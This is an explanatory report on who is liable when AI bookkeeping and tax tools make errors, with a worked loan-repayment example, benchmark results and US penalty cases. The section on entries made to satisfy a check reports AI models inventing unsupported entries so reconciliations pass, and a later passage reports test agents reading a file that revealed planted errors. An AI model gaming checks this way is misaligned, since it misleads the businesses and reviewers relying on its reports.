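# Who bears responsibility when AI-prepared financial records are wrong

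## What does AI do in bookkeeping and tax filing, and what does "responsible" mean?

Bookkeeping is the recording of what a business earns, spends, owns and owes. These records feed the annual accounts, which feed the tax return. Until recently, people made the entries and software added them up. Accounting and tax products now contain AI that reads the documents, categorizes each payment and helps draft the return. The AI makes mistakes, and a business that relies on it may pay too little tax or report the wrong profit to its bank. Who is responsible depends on the consequence in question, because tax law, professional rules, contract law and criminal law each have their own rules about who is responsible, and most of those rules are older than the software.

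HMRC (2026), the UK tax authority, reported that approximately 90% of returns in 2024 to 2025 came through third-party software. That figure includes software without AI, so it doesn't show how many returns AI prepared. *Testimony of Henrietta Thomas* (Thomas, 2026), given to a US House subcommittee, offers a closer indication of AI use. Thomas, an executive at the accounting software company Xero, reported that more than 2.6 million of its almost 5 million customers used its AI features in the twelve months to March 2026.

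### From receipt to audit

When a building company buys $90 of fuel on its card, the purchase produces a receipt and a line on the bank statement. Both can now get into the books without anyone typing them in. An automatic feed imports the bank line. An employee photographs the receipt, and AI extracts the supplier, date and amount.

Financial Cents' *The State of AI in Accounting & Bookkeeping 2026* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many accountants use AI at each step. It surveyed 486 North American accountants and bookkeepers, most of them owners of small firms. Financial Cents sells AI features to such firms. The survey's figures for each task cover only the roughly 380 respondents whose firms already use AI, 47% of whom use it for data entry or document extraction.

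Next the bookkeeper assigns the payment to an account. The ledger, the record of all the business's transactions, has separate accounts for vehicle costs, sales, cash at the bank, loans and so on. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into at least two accounts, as a debit in one and an equal credit in another. Here the bookkeeper debits vehicle costs by $90, which raises the expense, and credits the bank account by $90, which lowers the cash. Total debits must always equal total credits, so the bookkeeper can catch a missing half or an unequal amount by comparing them. This check cannot catch a misclassification, meaning a real transaction in the wrong account. If the fuel goes to office supplies, debits and credits still agree. University of Maine Cooperative Extension's *Keeping Your Business on Track, Part I* therefore overstates the value of these built-in checks when it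 says they ensure accuracy.

AI has the most discretion when it chooses the account for a transaction, and 42% of the Financial Cents group use AI for this step. For example, Intuit, which sells QuickBooks, says its Accounting Agent files a gas station charge under vehicle expense. According to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*, the agent groups the transactions it rates as very likely correct under the heading "Ready to post", and the user can post the whole group with one click. The agent matches and posts some payments without being asked, such as payroll that Intuit handled, and adds a badge to show that it did so.

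Reconciliation means comparing the ledger with an outside record, usually the bank statement, and explaining every difference. The $90 credit in the ledger should match a $90 payment on the statement. Xero's AI, JAX, reconciled 40 million bank lines in the year to March 2026, according to Thomas, and Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026) put the total above 100 million by August. JAX reconciles only the lines where its confidence is high and leaves the rest to the user. The screen shows whether each result came from a match, a rule, memory or a prediction.

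Reconciling a line in Xero also gives it an account code, so a line marked "reconciled" may have an account that AI chose and no outside record has confirmed. The bank statement proves the amount, date and recipient of a payment, but not that it was coded to the right account.

Software may also raise an anomaly flag, a warning that a transaction looks unusual. Intuit markets these flags as quality control. Its agent can also search a company's reports for duplicates, miscategorised items and income that belongs to a later period. The search does not yet cover every account, and Intuit describes it as a supplemental review.

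At year end, the ledger totals are used to prepare the accounts, which include a profit and loss statement and a balance sheet of what the business owns and owes. Among the Financial Cents respondents, 40% use AI for financial reporting and commentary. Gaetano (2026), in *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant*, reported that Pilot, a bookkeeping company, had launched an AI system that it presents as covering the full scope of bookkeeping and financial reporting.

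A tax return is based on the accounts, but its figures can differ from them. *Using apps, AI and online tax tools safely*, by LITRG, a British group that advises people on low incomes, gives the example of a sole trader who pays an £80 phone bill, half of it for private calls. The app may record the full £80 under phone costs with a note about private use, which is a fair record of what happened. But only £40 should be claimed on the return, and somebody has to make sure the private half is left out.

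Small firms use AI least for tax preparation, at 9%, but vendors are expanding into it. Intuit, which also owns the TurboTax filing service, told investors in its *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) that it had helped customers file 39 million returns that year. It expects to offer an AI-based filing process for the vast majority of tax situations.

The last step is the audit, an independent examination of the accounts, which most small companies never have. Auditors and the companies they audit now both use AI. According to Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*, 81% of professionals at tax and audit firms use it regularly. *Luca IQ launches with e-file approved tax engine for CPA firms* (Gaetano, 2026) noted that Workday, which sells finance software to larger companies, was promoting a "Financial Audit Agent".

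### Tax engines, language models and agents

Three quite different kinds of software do this work, often inside one product.

A tax engine is a program of fixed rules. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that builds one, divides filing into collecting the documents, entering the information, and calculating the return. The engine does the calculation. The IRS, the US tax authority, publishes its rules in English and has no engine of its own, so each vendor's programmers must turn the text into code. For instance, the first income line of the personal return adds up the wages from every employer and then makes certain subtractions. The same inputs always give the same outputs, so an error affects every customer with the same facts, and a programmer can find the faulty line of code.

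A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, produces its answer from patterns learned in training, and Bock and colleagues found that the models they tested could give different figures for the same return on different runs. Models have improved since then but are still less reliable than a calculation engine. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, gave current models the facts of test returns and asked for the finished figures, and the best model got 66% of the returns entirely right. When they had a model write the tax forms out as code, and corrected the code against worked examples, the resulting program got all 51 test returns right. A sensible product therefore uses a language model for reading and sorting and an engine for the sums. This protects only the arithmetic, because an engine that receives a wrong profit figure will still calculate the wrong tax.

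An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a series of steps without a prompt for each. According to *What AI Agents Actually Mean for CPA Firms*, an article by an AI vendor's chief executive (Yue, 2026), most current tools answer the accountant's question and leave the accountant to act on the answer, while an agent posts the entry itself.

How the AI is used matters for responsibility. An accountant who copies a chatbot's suggestion into the ledger has made that entry. When an agent posts 300 entries overnight, nobody has looked at them, and the human decision was to let the agent run. Financial Cents launched its own agents in September 2026, and O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Financial Cents Launches AI Agents to Eliminate Accounting Busywork* that each accounting firm decides how much the agents do on their own.

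Work done in a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude happens outside the accounting system, and so outside its audit trail, which records who or what made each entry, when, and on what evidence. In the Financial Cents survey, 96% of AI-using respondents had a general chatbot at their firm, while 58% had AI features inside the ledger software.

### The loan example

This report compares the rules by applying them to one error. A US company owes a bank $200,000 at the start of the year and repays $50,000 of it by year-end. Its AI bookkeeping tool posts the repayments as business expenses.

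Money from a genuine loan is not income, as the IRS tells small businesses, so repaying it is not an expense. Big Ideas for Small Business describes a construction business owner who tried to deduct the repayment of a $20,000 loan and found that it was not deductible. Chase's *Are your business loans tax deductible?* explains that a business can generally deduct the interest part of a loan payment but not the principal. The bank feed may show only a single monthly payment to a lender, which looks much like rent or an insurance premium, so it is easy to record the principal as an expense by mistake. The $50,000 here is all principal.

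The correct entry debits the loan account, which reduces the debt, and credits the bank account. The tool debits an expense account instead.

| | Correct books | The AI tool's books |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to the lender | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expense from the repayments | $0 | $50,000 |
| Loan still owed at the year end | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Effect on federal tax | none | $10,500 too little |

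Every entry balances, and the bank reconciliation passes because $50,000 did leave the account on the dates in the ledger. No anomaly flag appears, since a similar sum goes to the same payee each month. But the ledger understates profit before tax by $50,000 and overstates the loan by the same amount. At the 21% federal corporate rate, the company underpays its tax by $10,500. Of the outside records a company ordinarily holds, only the lender's statement exposes the error, and a person or program has to compare its $150,000 balance with the ledger's $200,000.

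### Five kinds of responsibility

The company is the taxpayer, and the return is filed in its name. Its officers run it and sign its documents. The other parties include the practitioner (an outside accountant, lawyer or other adviser who does tax or accounting work for clients), the vendor of the AI tool, and the model developer, often a separate business from the vendor, that built the AI model inside the tool. The company may also have an auditor.

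Industry writing tends to describe their positions with one word, "accountability". In AAT Comment's *When software gets it wrong, who's accountable?*, Hannah Dolan of the AAT, a British body for accounting technicians, argues that the business owner stays accountable whatever the software did. On an earnings call, which is not a contract, Intuit told investors that it offers customers a human expert who "reviews, signs and takes accountability for their return". Both can be right because they use the word differently. A professional who signs a return takes on duties and can face penalties, which software cannot, but the customer still owes the tax. "Accountability" can mean at least five things, and under some facts a different party could be accountable for the $50,000 error in each sense.

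The first kind of responsibility is owing the tax, which does not depend on fault. The $10,500 is due to the IRS however the error arose. Who owes it depends on the form of the business. An ordinary corporation (a "C corporation") pays tax on its own profit, according to the IRS's *Starting a Business and Keeping Records* (2024), and the loan example assumes one. In a sole proprietorship the owner would owe the money personally, and in a partnership the partners would. The British position on software is similar. LITRG warns that HMRC will normally hold the taxpayer responsible for the entries even when an app files the return. HMRC's *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you're a software developer* also call for the software itself to remind users that they are responsible for accuracy.

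A penalty is a charge on top of the tax, and it usually depends on how the person behaved. The company may face one for carelessness, but may avoid it with a good enough explanation. US law also has separate penalties for paid preparers. If the practitioner who prepared the return had read the loan agreement, seen that the "expenses" were repayments, and left the deduction in, the practitioner might pay a penalty while the company, which told its adviser everything, pays none.

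Professional discipline threatens a person's right to practise, through a reprimand, a suspension or the loss of a licence. In Britain, HMRC considers action against tax agents, not their clients, when the agents breach its Standard for Agents, for example by sharing their HMRC sign-in details. In the loan example, the auditor could face discipline for signing off the accounts without asking the bank what the company owed, but a vendor without a licence could not lose one.

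Civil damages are money that one party must pay another for a loss it caused. The claimant must show that the other party breached a contract or legal duty and that the breach caused the loss. If the vendor had promised in writing that its tool would separate principal from interest, the company could sue the vendor for the cost of fixing the mistake, up to any limit in the contract. Suing the model developer would be harder, because the company probably has no contract with it.

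Criminal liability generally requires a guilty state of mind, so the tool's posting is not a crime by itself, but it can lead to one. If the chief financial officer receives the lender's statement in March, understands it, and still signs the return in April, the officer has knowingly reported a false figure to the IRS.

Each of the last four applies only if something else is true: the taxpayer or preparer was careless, a licence holder fell short of professional standards, someone broke a promise, or someone lied. If none of these is true and a tool just put repayments in the wrong account, the company owes $10,500 with interest, and everyone else may owe nothing.

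## How is AI-prepared financial work wrong, and how often?

Recording a loan repayment as an expense is a misclassification, and AI-prepared records go wrong in at least six other ways. An example of each appears below, with the results of the two ordinary checks, which test whether total debits equal total credits and whether the ledger agrees with the bank statement.

| Error | Example | The two ordinary checks | What would expose it |
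|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Loan principal goes to an expense account | Both pass | The lender's statement |
| Omission | An unpaid supplier bill never reaches the ledger | Both pass | The supplier's statement |
| Wrong period | A December repair, paid in January, goes into the next year's costs | Both pass | The dates on invoices paid just after the year end |
| Misread document | The AI reads a $1,860 bill as $1,680 | The bank reconciliation fails once the company pays | The bill itself |
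| Misapplied rule | The return includes a deduction that the company does not qualify for | Both pass | A person or program that knows the rule |
| Invented entry | The AI posts a $400 bank charge that the bank never made, so that the ledger agrees with the statement | Both pass | A request for the document behind the entry |
| Missed anomaly | The company pays one invoice twice and no flag appears | Both pass | A search for repeated invoice numbers |

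Only the misread bill fails a check, and only after the company pays it. Accounting software normally rejects an entry whose debits and credits differ, so the first check, whether the two are equal, rarely finds anything in AI-prepared books. The bank reconciliation can also find a payment that nobody entered.

Software can apply many more rules than these two. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generated a year of records for each of 30 imaginary Brazilian companies, planted two errors in each, and ran a fixed-rule program on them. One error in each company was of a kind that rules can find, such as a duplicated posting or an invoice that did not match the tax filing, and the program found it in 28 of the 30. The other was a cost in the wrong period, a tax credit on an ineligible purchase, an amount left in a temporary account, or personal spending among the business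 expenses. The program had no rules for these and found none. This is a limit of this program, since a programmer could in principle write a rule for each.

### Closing the books

At the end of each month a bookkeeper "closes" the books by recording whatever is missing, reconciling the accounts and settling the balances. In AccountingBench (July 2025), Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested whether language models could do this. It gave the models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared their balances with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's after the first month. The errors accumulated in later months.

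Errors accumulate because each month starts from the previous month's closing balances. In the loan example, the ledger overstates the debt by $50,000 after one year. If the tool treats another $50,000 of repayments the same way in the second year, the overstatement doubles. A small error repeated every month grows until someone compares the balance with an outside record.

The models of July 2025 are now out of date. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, ran a larger test of more recent models with Ramp, which sells finance software. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), 42 accounting specialists wrote 160 month-end tasks for ten imaginary companies, each with its own accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs. Nine models each attempted every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average.

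Partial credit overstates how useful the models are here, because a business needs the whole task done correctly. Even with eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks entirely right at least once. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 2.6% entirely right all eight times. A bookkeeper who ran the same job twice could easily get one correct answer and one wrong one.

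Benchek and colleagues also classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and no failures came from misusing the software. The models usually found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied them on the wrong basis.

In one practice task, a reconciliation misled the model Muse Spark 1.1. A law firm had paid $23,500 in contract attorney fees that its client would later repay, and had recorded them as an expense instead of an asset. The model was asked to reconcile the firm's list of client advances with the ledger and to look for misclassified costs. The list and the ledger's balance for client advances both showed zero because the fees were missing from both, and the model reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had read the bills but had not opened the document that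 made the fees recoverable.

Better models seem to reduce some kinds of error more than others. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, attributes 44% of the faulty results to misread instructions and 28% to a lack of professional judgment. One agent's spreadsheet paid a full monthly salary twice a month. The strongest agents made far fewer technical errors than weaker ones, but they misread instructions and misjudged standard practice about as often.

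### Choosing the account

For taxes, the choice of account matters more than almost anything else in the ledger, and estimates of how well AI chooses accounts vary widely. DualEntry, an accounting software company, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, and Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported a top overall score of 77.3%. The models did better on simple work. ERP News reported more than 90% accuracy on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much lower scores on the month-end close. In a later round, DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) still reported no model above 85%. Digits, another vendor, writes as though any leading model could already sort transactions as well as a human.

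Both companies sell products that compete with or build on these models, so their figures call for some caution. The least flattering result also comes from a vendor, the crypto accounting company Entendre Finance, whose employees wrote *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026). The paper tested 12 models on 118 entries that seven real organizations had posted for crypto transactions, giving the models the evidence behind each entry but not the entry itself. Counting the best of three attempts at each task, the models on average got the amounts right 97.8% of the time and the debit or credit side right 98.1% of the time, but chose the correct main account 56.3% of the time.

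These figures can all be right, because some transactions are much harder to classify than others. A fuel receipt has one obvious account. In the crypto test, a typical task offered 569 accounts, and the right one could depend on whether the other party belonged to the same corporate group or which trading strategy a payment served. A loan repayment is somewhere in between, because the loan agreement shows how to record it but the bank feed doesn't.

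This test graded the models against what each organization had posted, which may have been wrong or have reflected the organization's own conventions. Even so, most of the errors were in the choice of account. Ordinary checks test amounts, which the models nearly always copied correctly from the evidence.

Errors of omission are more common in work that starts from a pile of documents. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, gave six models sets of invoices, contracts and bank statements for imaginary businesses and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of cases. The authors counted the errors of another model, Gemini 3 Flash, across 480 sets:

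| Error by Gemini 3 Flash | Entries |
|---|---|
| Cited the wrong supporting documents | 3,890 |
| Left out a required entry | 1,033 |
| Added an entry that should not exist | 584 |
| Made an arithmetic error | 202 |
| Chose the wrong account | 85 |

The model rarely chose the wrong account, probably because the test gave it a short list of permitted accounts, whereas a real business may have hundreds. Omissions were twelve times as common, and they are hard to detect from the books alone. Grok 4.3 submitted only 40% of the entries it should have, but its balance sheet agreed fairly well with its entries because the same items were missing from both.

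Wrong citations may matter most for responsibility. In a smaller sample, 52% of Gemini's entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. The ledger is right in those cases, but a person who checks the cited document will find an invoice for something else.

### Entries made to satisfy a check

Unlike the other errors, an invented entry can result from a check on the books. Suppose the ledger shows $400 more in the bank than the statement does. A careful bookkeeper would look for the missing payment, but a model whose task ends when the two figures agree can post a made-up $400 bank charge instead. The reconciliation then passes, the company deducts the false charge, and the real payment stays out of the books.

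Some models in AccountingBench added entries with no support in the company's records so that the checks would pass. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford who compared how people and AI agents did the same work also reported in 2025 that agents made up data.

The more recent evidence is less direct but points to the same weakness. In about a third of the FinBalance sets, the documents contradicted each other, and the correct response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. Tumpati and colleagues then tried automatic feedback, using a program that calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's own entries, gave the model the difference between that and its reported balance sheet, and allowed one revision. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models they tried.

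The same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on that task fell by 52 points, Qwen 3's by 17 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 13, though the last drop could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed the models towards making the figures agree instead of checking whether the documents could agree at all.

A model can also post an entry based on real but inadequate evidence. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, a donor had restricted the use of $15,000. Claude Fable 5 released the money because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written authorization. Benchek and colleagues conclude that models need training to "refuse to post an entry the evidence does not support".

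AI-prepared work can be unsupported even when its figures are correct. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, includes four correct answers by Grok whose figures appear nowhere in what the agent had retrieved. Grok may have remembered or guessed them. The grading program accepted them because it checked only the number, and a reviewer who did the same would have accepted them too.

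### Whole tax returns

TaxCalcBench, which Column Tax's staff published in July 2025, tests only whether a model can calculate a tax return when given all the facts. Bock and colleagues tried four models on 51 fairly simple personal returns. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting every scored line right on 32% of them.

Many of the errors were tiny. For a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 used the percentage rates and calculated a tax of $2,789, but the IRS requires people with income under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. When Bock and colleagues accepted any line within $5 of the right answer, Gemini's score rose to 52%. The other errors were more serious, such as using the wrong poverty threshold to calculate a health insurance credit, which made every line that depended on it wrong.

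Han and colleagues ran current models on a version of the test for the 2025 tax year, with and without access to the web.

| Model | Returns entirely right, no web search | Returns entirely right, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

The returns are not identical to those of 2025, so the comparison with the older 32% is rough. Without web access, the newer models are only a little better, probably because tax rules change each year. For 2025, for example, the cap on deductions for state and local taxes became $40,000 for most filers and less for those with income above $500,000. A model that learned the previous year's rule will get the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

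Errors also clustered in two other tests. Columbia DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, evaluated nine models as tax-filing agents and found that the stronger ones made most of their remaining mistakes on a few issues. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers research into US corporate tax, the best model scored 77.64% overall. The best score on numbers and calculations was 87.97%, while no model exceeded 74% on forms and filings. A practitioner with limited time would do better to check difficult deductions than to recheck the arithmetic.

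### Finding other people's errors

AI also reviews financial records, where it can err by missing an anomaly or raising a false alarm. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) built FinED-Bench to measure both kinds of error. It has 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, such as research reports and contracts, with 4,123 planted errors. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, several versions of Qwen, and two small models specialized in finance, Fin-R1 and Dianjin-R1. None is a current leading model, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can find today.

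The hardest errors required reasoning across a document, such as when growth was given as 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table. GPT-4o found 57% of these errors and the human reviewers found 44%, but only 28% of GPT-4o's flags for them were correct, compared with 85% of the humans' flags. GPT-4o scored 48% and the humans 64% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, across all the errors. GPT-4o had also helped to write and filter the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

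Theodoro and Theodoro saw the same trade-off in their Brazilian records. Across 60 imaginary companies, adding an AI agent's findings to those of an improved rules program caught 9 more real errors but raised 123 more false alarms. An earlier round with stronger agents had looked better, but in most of the examined runs the agents had read a file in the test folder that contained information about the planted errors. Theodoro and Theodoro treat both rounds as exploratory, the earlier one because of that file and the 60-company one because a safeguard on their scoring program failed.

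False alarms cost money and test people's patience, and auditors have the same problem. Theodoro and Theodoro put the cost of each false alarm at 250 reais of professional time and the cost of each missed error at the expected fine. At those costs, the better choice of software depended partly on how likely the tax authority was to audit.

### Why a test score is not an error rate

None of these percentages is the chance that a particular company's books are wrong, partly because a score depends on what the testers count. In the same TaxCalcBench runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32% of the returns right and 81% of the lines. Neither figure measures how large the errors are in dollars. A return that is off by $3 fails the strict test, and so does one that is off by $10,500.

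Testers also choose difficult work. Benchek and colleagues selected their companies partly because three leading models had scored badly on the tasks. A small business's ledger consists largely of the same suppliers, rent and payroll every month, so an AI tool in daily use may be right far more often than the test suggests. But it also does far more work. If a tool posts 1,000 transactions a month and chooses the right account for 98% of them, it makes 20 mistakes a month, or 240 a year, and the business does not know which transactions are wrong.

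Real products add safeguards around the model, such as confidence ratings for each transaction and a separate tax engine. The tests mostly leave these out, along with the bookkeeper who knows that the monthly payment to First National is for a loan. Benchek and colleagues excluded every task that needed a person's involvement, so their models could not ask about an unfamiliar payment, as a junior accountant would. But the tests are easier than real work in that they usually supply clean and complete documents, whereas real businesses lose receipts.

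The people who check AI's work make mistakes too. In a 2024 survey by Gartner, a research company, cited by He et al., 18% of financial staff made errors daily and 59% made several a month. Few of the tests of AI also gave accountants the same tasks under the same conditions, so an AI score of 56% does not show how far AI falls short of the person it would replace.

Field evidence would be better, but there is little of it. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2026) includes a survey of 277 accountants. According to Benchek and colleagues' summary, the accountants found that AI improved the quality of their work, although they worried about data security and their jobs. That is encouraging, but the survey measures the accountants' confidence in the books rather than the number of errors left in them, because an accountant who has missed a misclassified loan will also report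 that the work went well.

Measuring the actual error rate would require taking a random sample of entries from live ledgers after users had made their corrections, rebuilding each entry from the underlying documents, and totaling the number and dollar value of the differences. None of the tests above did this. Vendors are in the best position to do it, since their software can record both the account the AI chose and any change the user made afterwards.

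## Who owes the tax and the penalties when a return is wrong?

When one of these errors reaches a tax return, the taxpayer owes the missing tax, plus interest from the day it was due, even with a good excuse, but an excuse can help with the penalty. In three of the American cases below, taxpayers who blamed their software had already conceded that they owed the tax and went to court only over the penalty.

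Errors can also make taxpayers pay too much. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) points out that a language model may never mention a credit or deduction that the user doesn't know to ask about. No penalty arises in that case, and quite possibly nobody notices the error.

### The American penalty and its defence

Section 6662 of the US tax code sets the accuracy-related penalty at 20% of the underpaid tax. The grounds for the penalty include negligence and a substantial understatement of tax. Negligence means failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the tax law, which includes failing to keep adequate books. An individual's understatement is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. For an ordinary corporation, it must exceed both $10,000 and 10%, but any understatement above $10 million is also substantial.

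In the loan example the company underpaid by $10,500, so the penalty would be $2,100. The understatement is more than $10,000, and it is also more than 10% of the correct tax if that tax is below $105,000. At a 21% rate, that means taxable income below $500,000. A company with less income than that faces the penalty even if nobody was negligent, while a more profitable one faces it only for negligence.

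Section 6664(c) lifts the penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Judges decide this case by case, and under the Treasury's regulations the most important factor is usually how hard the taxpayer tried to work out the correct tax. The taxpayer's experience and education also count. An isolated copying or arithmetic error can be consistent with reasonable cause.

JD Supra's *Avoiding IRS Accuracy Penalties for a Substantial Underpayment of Tax* describes two other defences to a substantial understatement: substantial legal authority for the position, or a reasonable basis for it plus disclosure on the return. Neither would help with the loan, because no reasonable argument supports deducting principal, and a company that doesn't know the deduction is wrong would not know to disclose it.

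A company that finds the mistake itself can avoid the accuracy-related penalty on the extra tax by filing a corrected return before the IRS contacts it about an examination. Under the regulations, that tax then counts as if the original return had shown it.

### When taxpayers blame the software

In *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the U.S. Tax Court wrote that "Tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs into ..." a sentence judges have repeated since. Michael Bunney had withdrawn $125,000 from his retirement accounts and given $111,600 of it to his former wife. The court held that he, not his former wife, owed the tax on the withdrawals. The IRS also sought a $16,816 negligence penalty, and the court did not accept his use of tax software as a defense for the errors he had conceded.

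Lam (2010) is closer to the errors AI bookkeeping tools make, because one of the errors was a misclassification. Aileen Lam used TurboTax for her 2004 and 2005 returns and mistakenly reported capital losses from trading on the schedule for business income and expenses. She also deducted losses on a property where her father lived rent free. The U.S. Tax Court accepted that she had acted in good faith but found no flaw in TurboTax. She had not consulted a professional or looked at the IRS website, so she owed penalties of $1,013.80 and $867.80 on top of the tax.

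Good faith alone was therefore not enough, and a taxpayer who blames the program needs evidence. In *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), two people who had recently sold a home each claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time buyers and blamed TurboTax for the error. They gave the court neither the program's instructions nor a record of what they had typed. The judge thought TurboTax was unlikely to produce a result contrary to the tax code if a user followed its instructions properly, and upheld both penalties.

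The courts decided the next two cases on the size of the error and whether the taxpayer had reviewed the return. Candice and Randall Busch paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, and Mrs Busch typed that figure into a program that, by their account, did not accept cents. The return claimed $2,120,125 and showed no taxable income, and the couple received a refund of all the tax withheld from their wages. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Candice L. Busch et al. v. Commissioner* (2022), the judge agreed that people make honest mistakes with software and said that not every one deserves a penalty. But the judge also said that the figure stuck out "like a sore thumb" and that the couple's real mistake was failing to review the return.

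Kurt Olsen did review his return. His wife had received interest from a family trust, reported on a form that neither of them had seen before, so he bought a more advanced version of his tax software. He entered the trust's name and number correctly but made a mistake that kept the interest off the return. He then ran the program's checks, which did not find the omission. A missing line is much harder to see than a deduction with two extra digits. In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), the court called Olsen's mistake an isolated error and lifted a $1,859 penalty.

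Olsen won even though the program had not malfunctioned, which annoyed some tax lawyers. Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, says the court wrongly approved the "TurboTax defense". The decision also gives other taxpayers little to rely on, because the judge found Olsen a credible witness and confined the decision to its "unique facts and circumstances". Neither Olsen nor Busch is a precedent, because both went through the court's procedure for small cases.

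In *Bulakites v. Comm'r* (2017), the U.S. Tax Court notes that Barry Bulakites, an insurance consultant, blamed tax software for luring him into some of his deductions. According to Smalley (2017), in *Reliance on tax software does not let taxpayer off the hook*, he deducted $31,000 of interest in one year and $48,000 in the next on a loan secured by his home. He had certainly paid the lender something, but he produced no loan documents, only his own testimony about how the payments divided between principal and interest, so the court disallowed the whole deduction. It also upheld the penalties. A company whose AI tool has combined principal and interest in a single expense account could end up in the same position and lose the deduction even for interest it did pay.

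### What if the program really was at fault?

The best indication of whether a software error can excuse a penalty comes from a 2025 case about a different penalty. Dealers Auto Auction had to report cash payments above $10,000. It missed some reports in 2014 and bought software to help. In 2016 the new system produced 116 reports, but the IRS decided that another 266 were due, and the penalties came to $118,140. The IRS argued that a software malfunction can never be an excuse. The Tax Court rejected that "blanket assertion" (Gray Reed, *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting*, 2025).

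The company still lost. It could not show that the software had failed, or that its staff had installed it correctly, learned to use it and entered accurate data. According to Ling, in *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*, the court thought the company should have realized something was wrong when the number of reports it recorded fell from 212 in 2014 to 116. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* notes that the judge distinguished this penalty, which has its own test for events beyond the filer's control, from the accuracy-related penalty. For the accuracy-related penalty, there is only a footnote in Morales, which suggests that reliance on software might be reasonable if there is proof of a programming or instructional error.

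None of these programs read a bank line and decided what the payment was for, as an AI bookkeeping tool does. The sentence from Bunney assumes that the user supplies the facts and the program applies the rules. In the loan example, the bank feed was accurate and the tool introduced the mistake, so the taxpayer has a better argument than Lam had. Procedurally Taxing, a blog on tax procedure, notes that blaming software generally works better when the program got the tax treatment wrong than when the taxpayer missed a clerical error that any review would catch.

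But the company would still have to show a reasonable review, which would be hard here. After a year of payments to the bank, its balance sheet showed the same loan balance as at the start. An owner who read only the profit and loss statement would miss this, but anyone who checked the loan balance would notice it. The defence is therefore most useful for mistakes that a sensible check doesn't catch.

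Mock and Shurtz, in *The TurboTax Defense*, argued that the Treasury should write detailed rules on when an individual may rely on software. Without such rules, a taxpayer who lets AI sort a year of transactions cannot know beforehand how much checking is enough.

### Could an AI tool count as an adviser?

Relying on a human adviser can protect a taxpayer from penalties where relying on software does not. In George v. Commissioner, decided in February 2026, the Tax Court refused to penalize the owners of a poultry business who had claimed research credits on the advice of a consultancy called alliantgroup. American courts generally look for a competent adviser, a taxpayer who gave the adviser complete and accurate information, and actual, good-faith reliance on the advice.

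Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026) quotes the evidence that a company reasonably relied on its consultancy, alliantgroup. The consultancy had more than 12 years of experience and assigned a lawyer who specialized in agricultural research credits, and the company's long-standing accountants had recommended it. Its staff had open access to the books and interviewed employees from senior executives to field technicians. The study took three years, and the court thought it reasonable to trust work that thorough.

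Hiring a professional doesn't guarantee relief from penalties. In Ataya (2025), the Tax Court upheld penalties against taxpayers who had left dividends off their return, even though they claimed to have relied on a preparer (Current Federal Tax Developments, *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*). Clients also can't ignore an obvious mistake, such as a column that the accountant added up wrong.

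A company that used an AI tool would have trouble claiming that it relied on professional advice. The Treasury's regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer", and the Tax Court held in Dasent (2018) that tax software is not professional advice. If a judge set both aside and applied the three conditions anyway, the company would need a reason to think that the tool was competent to classify loan payments, and a vendor's marketing is a poor one. The tool had the bank feed but not the loan agreement, the one document that settled the question. And a user who had clicked past a warning to check the results would find it hard to claim good-faith reliance on them.

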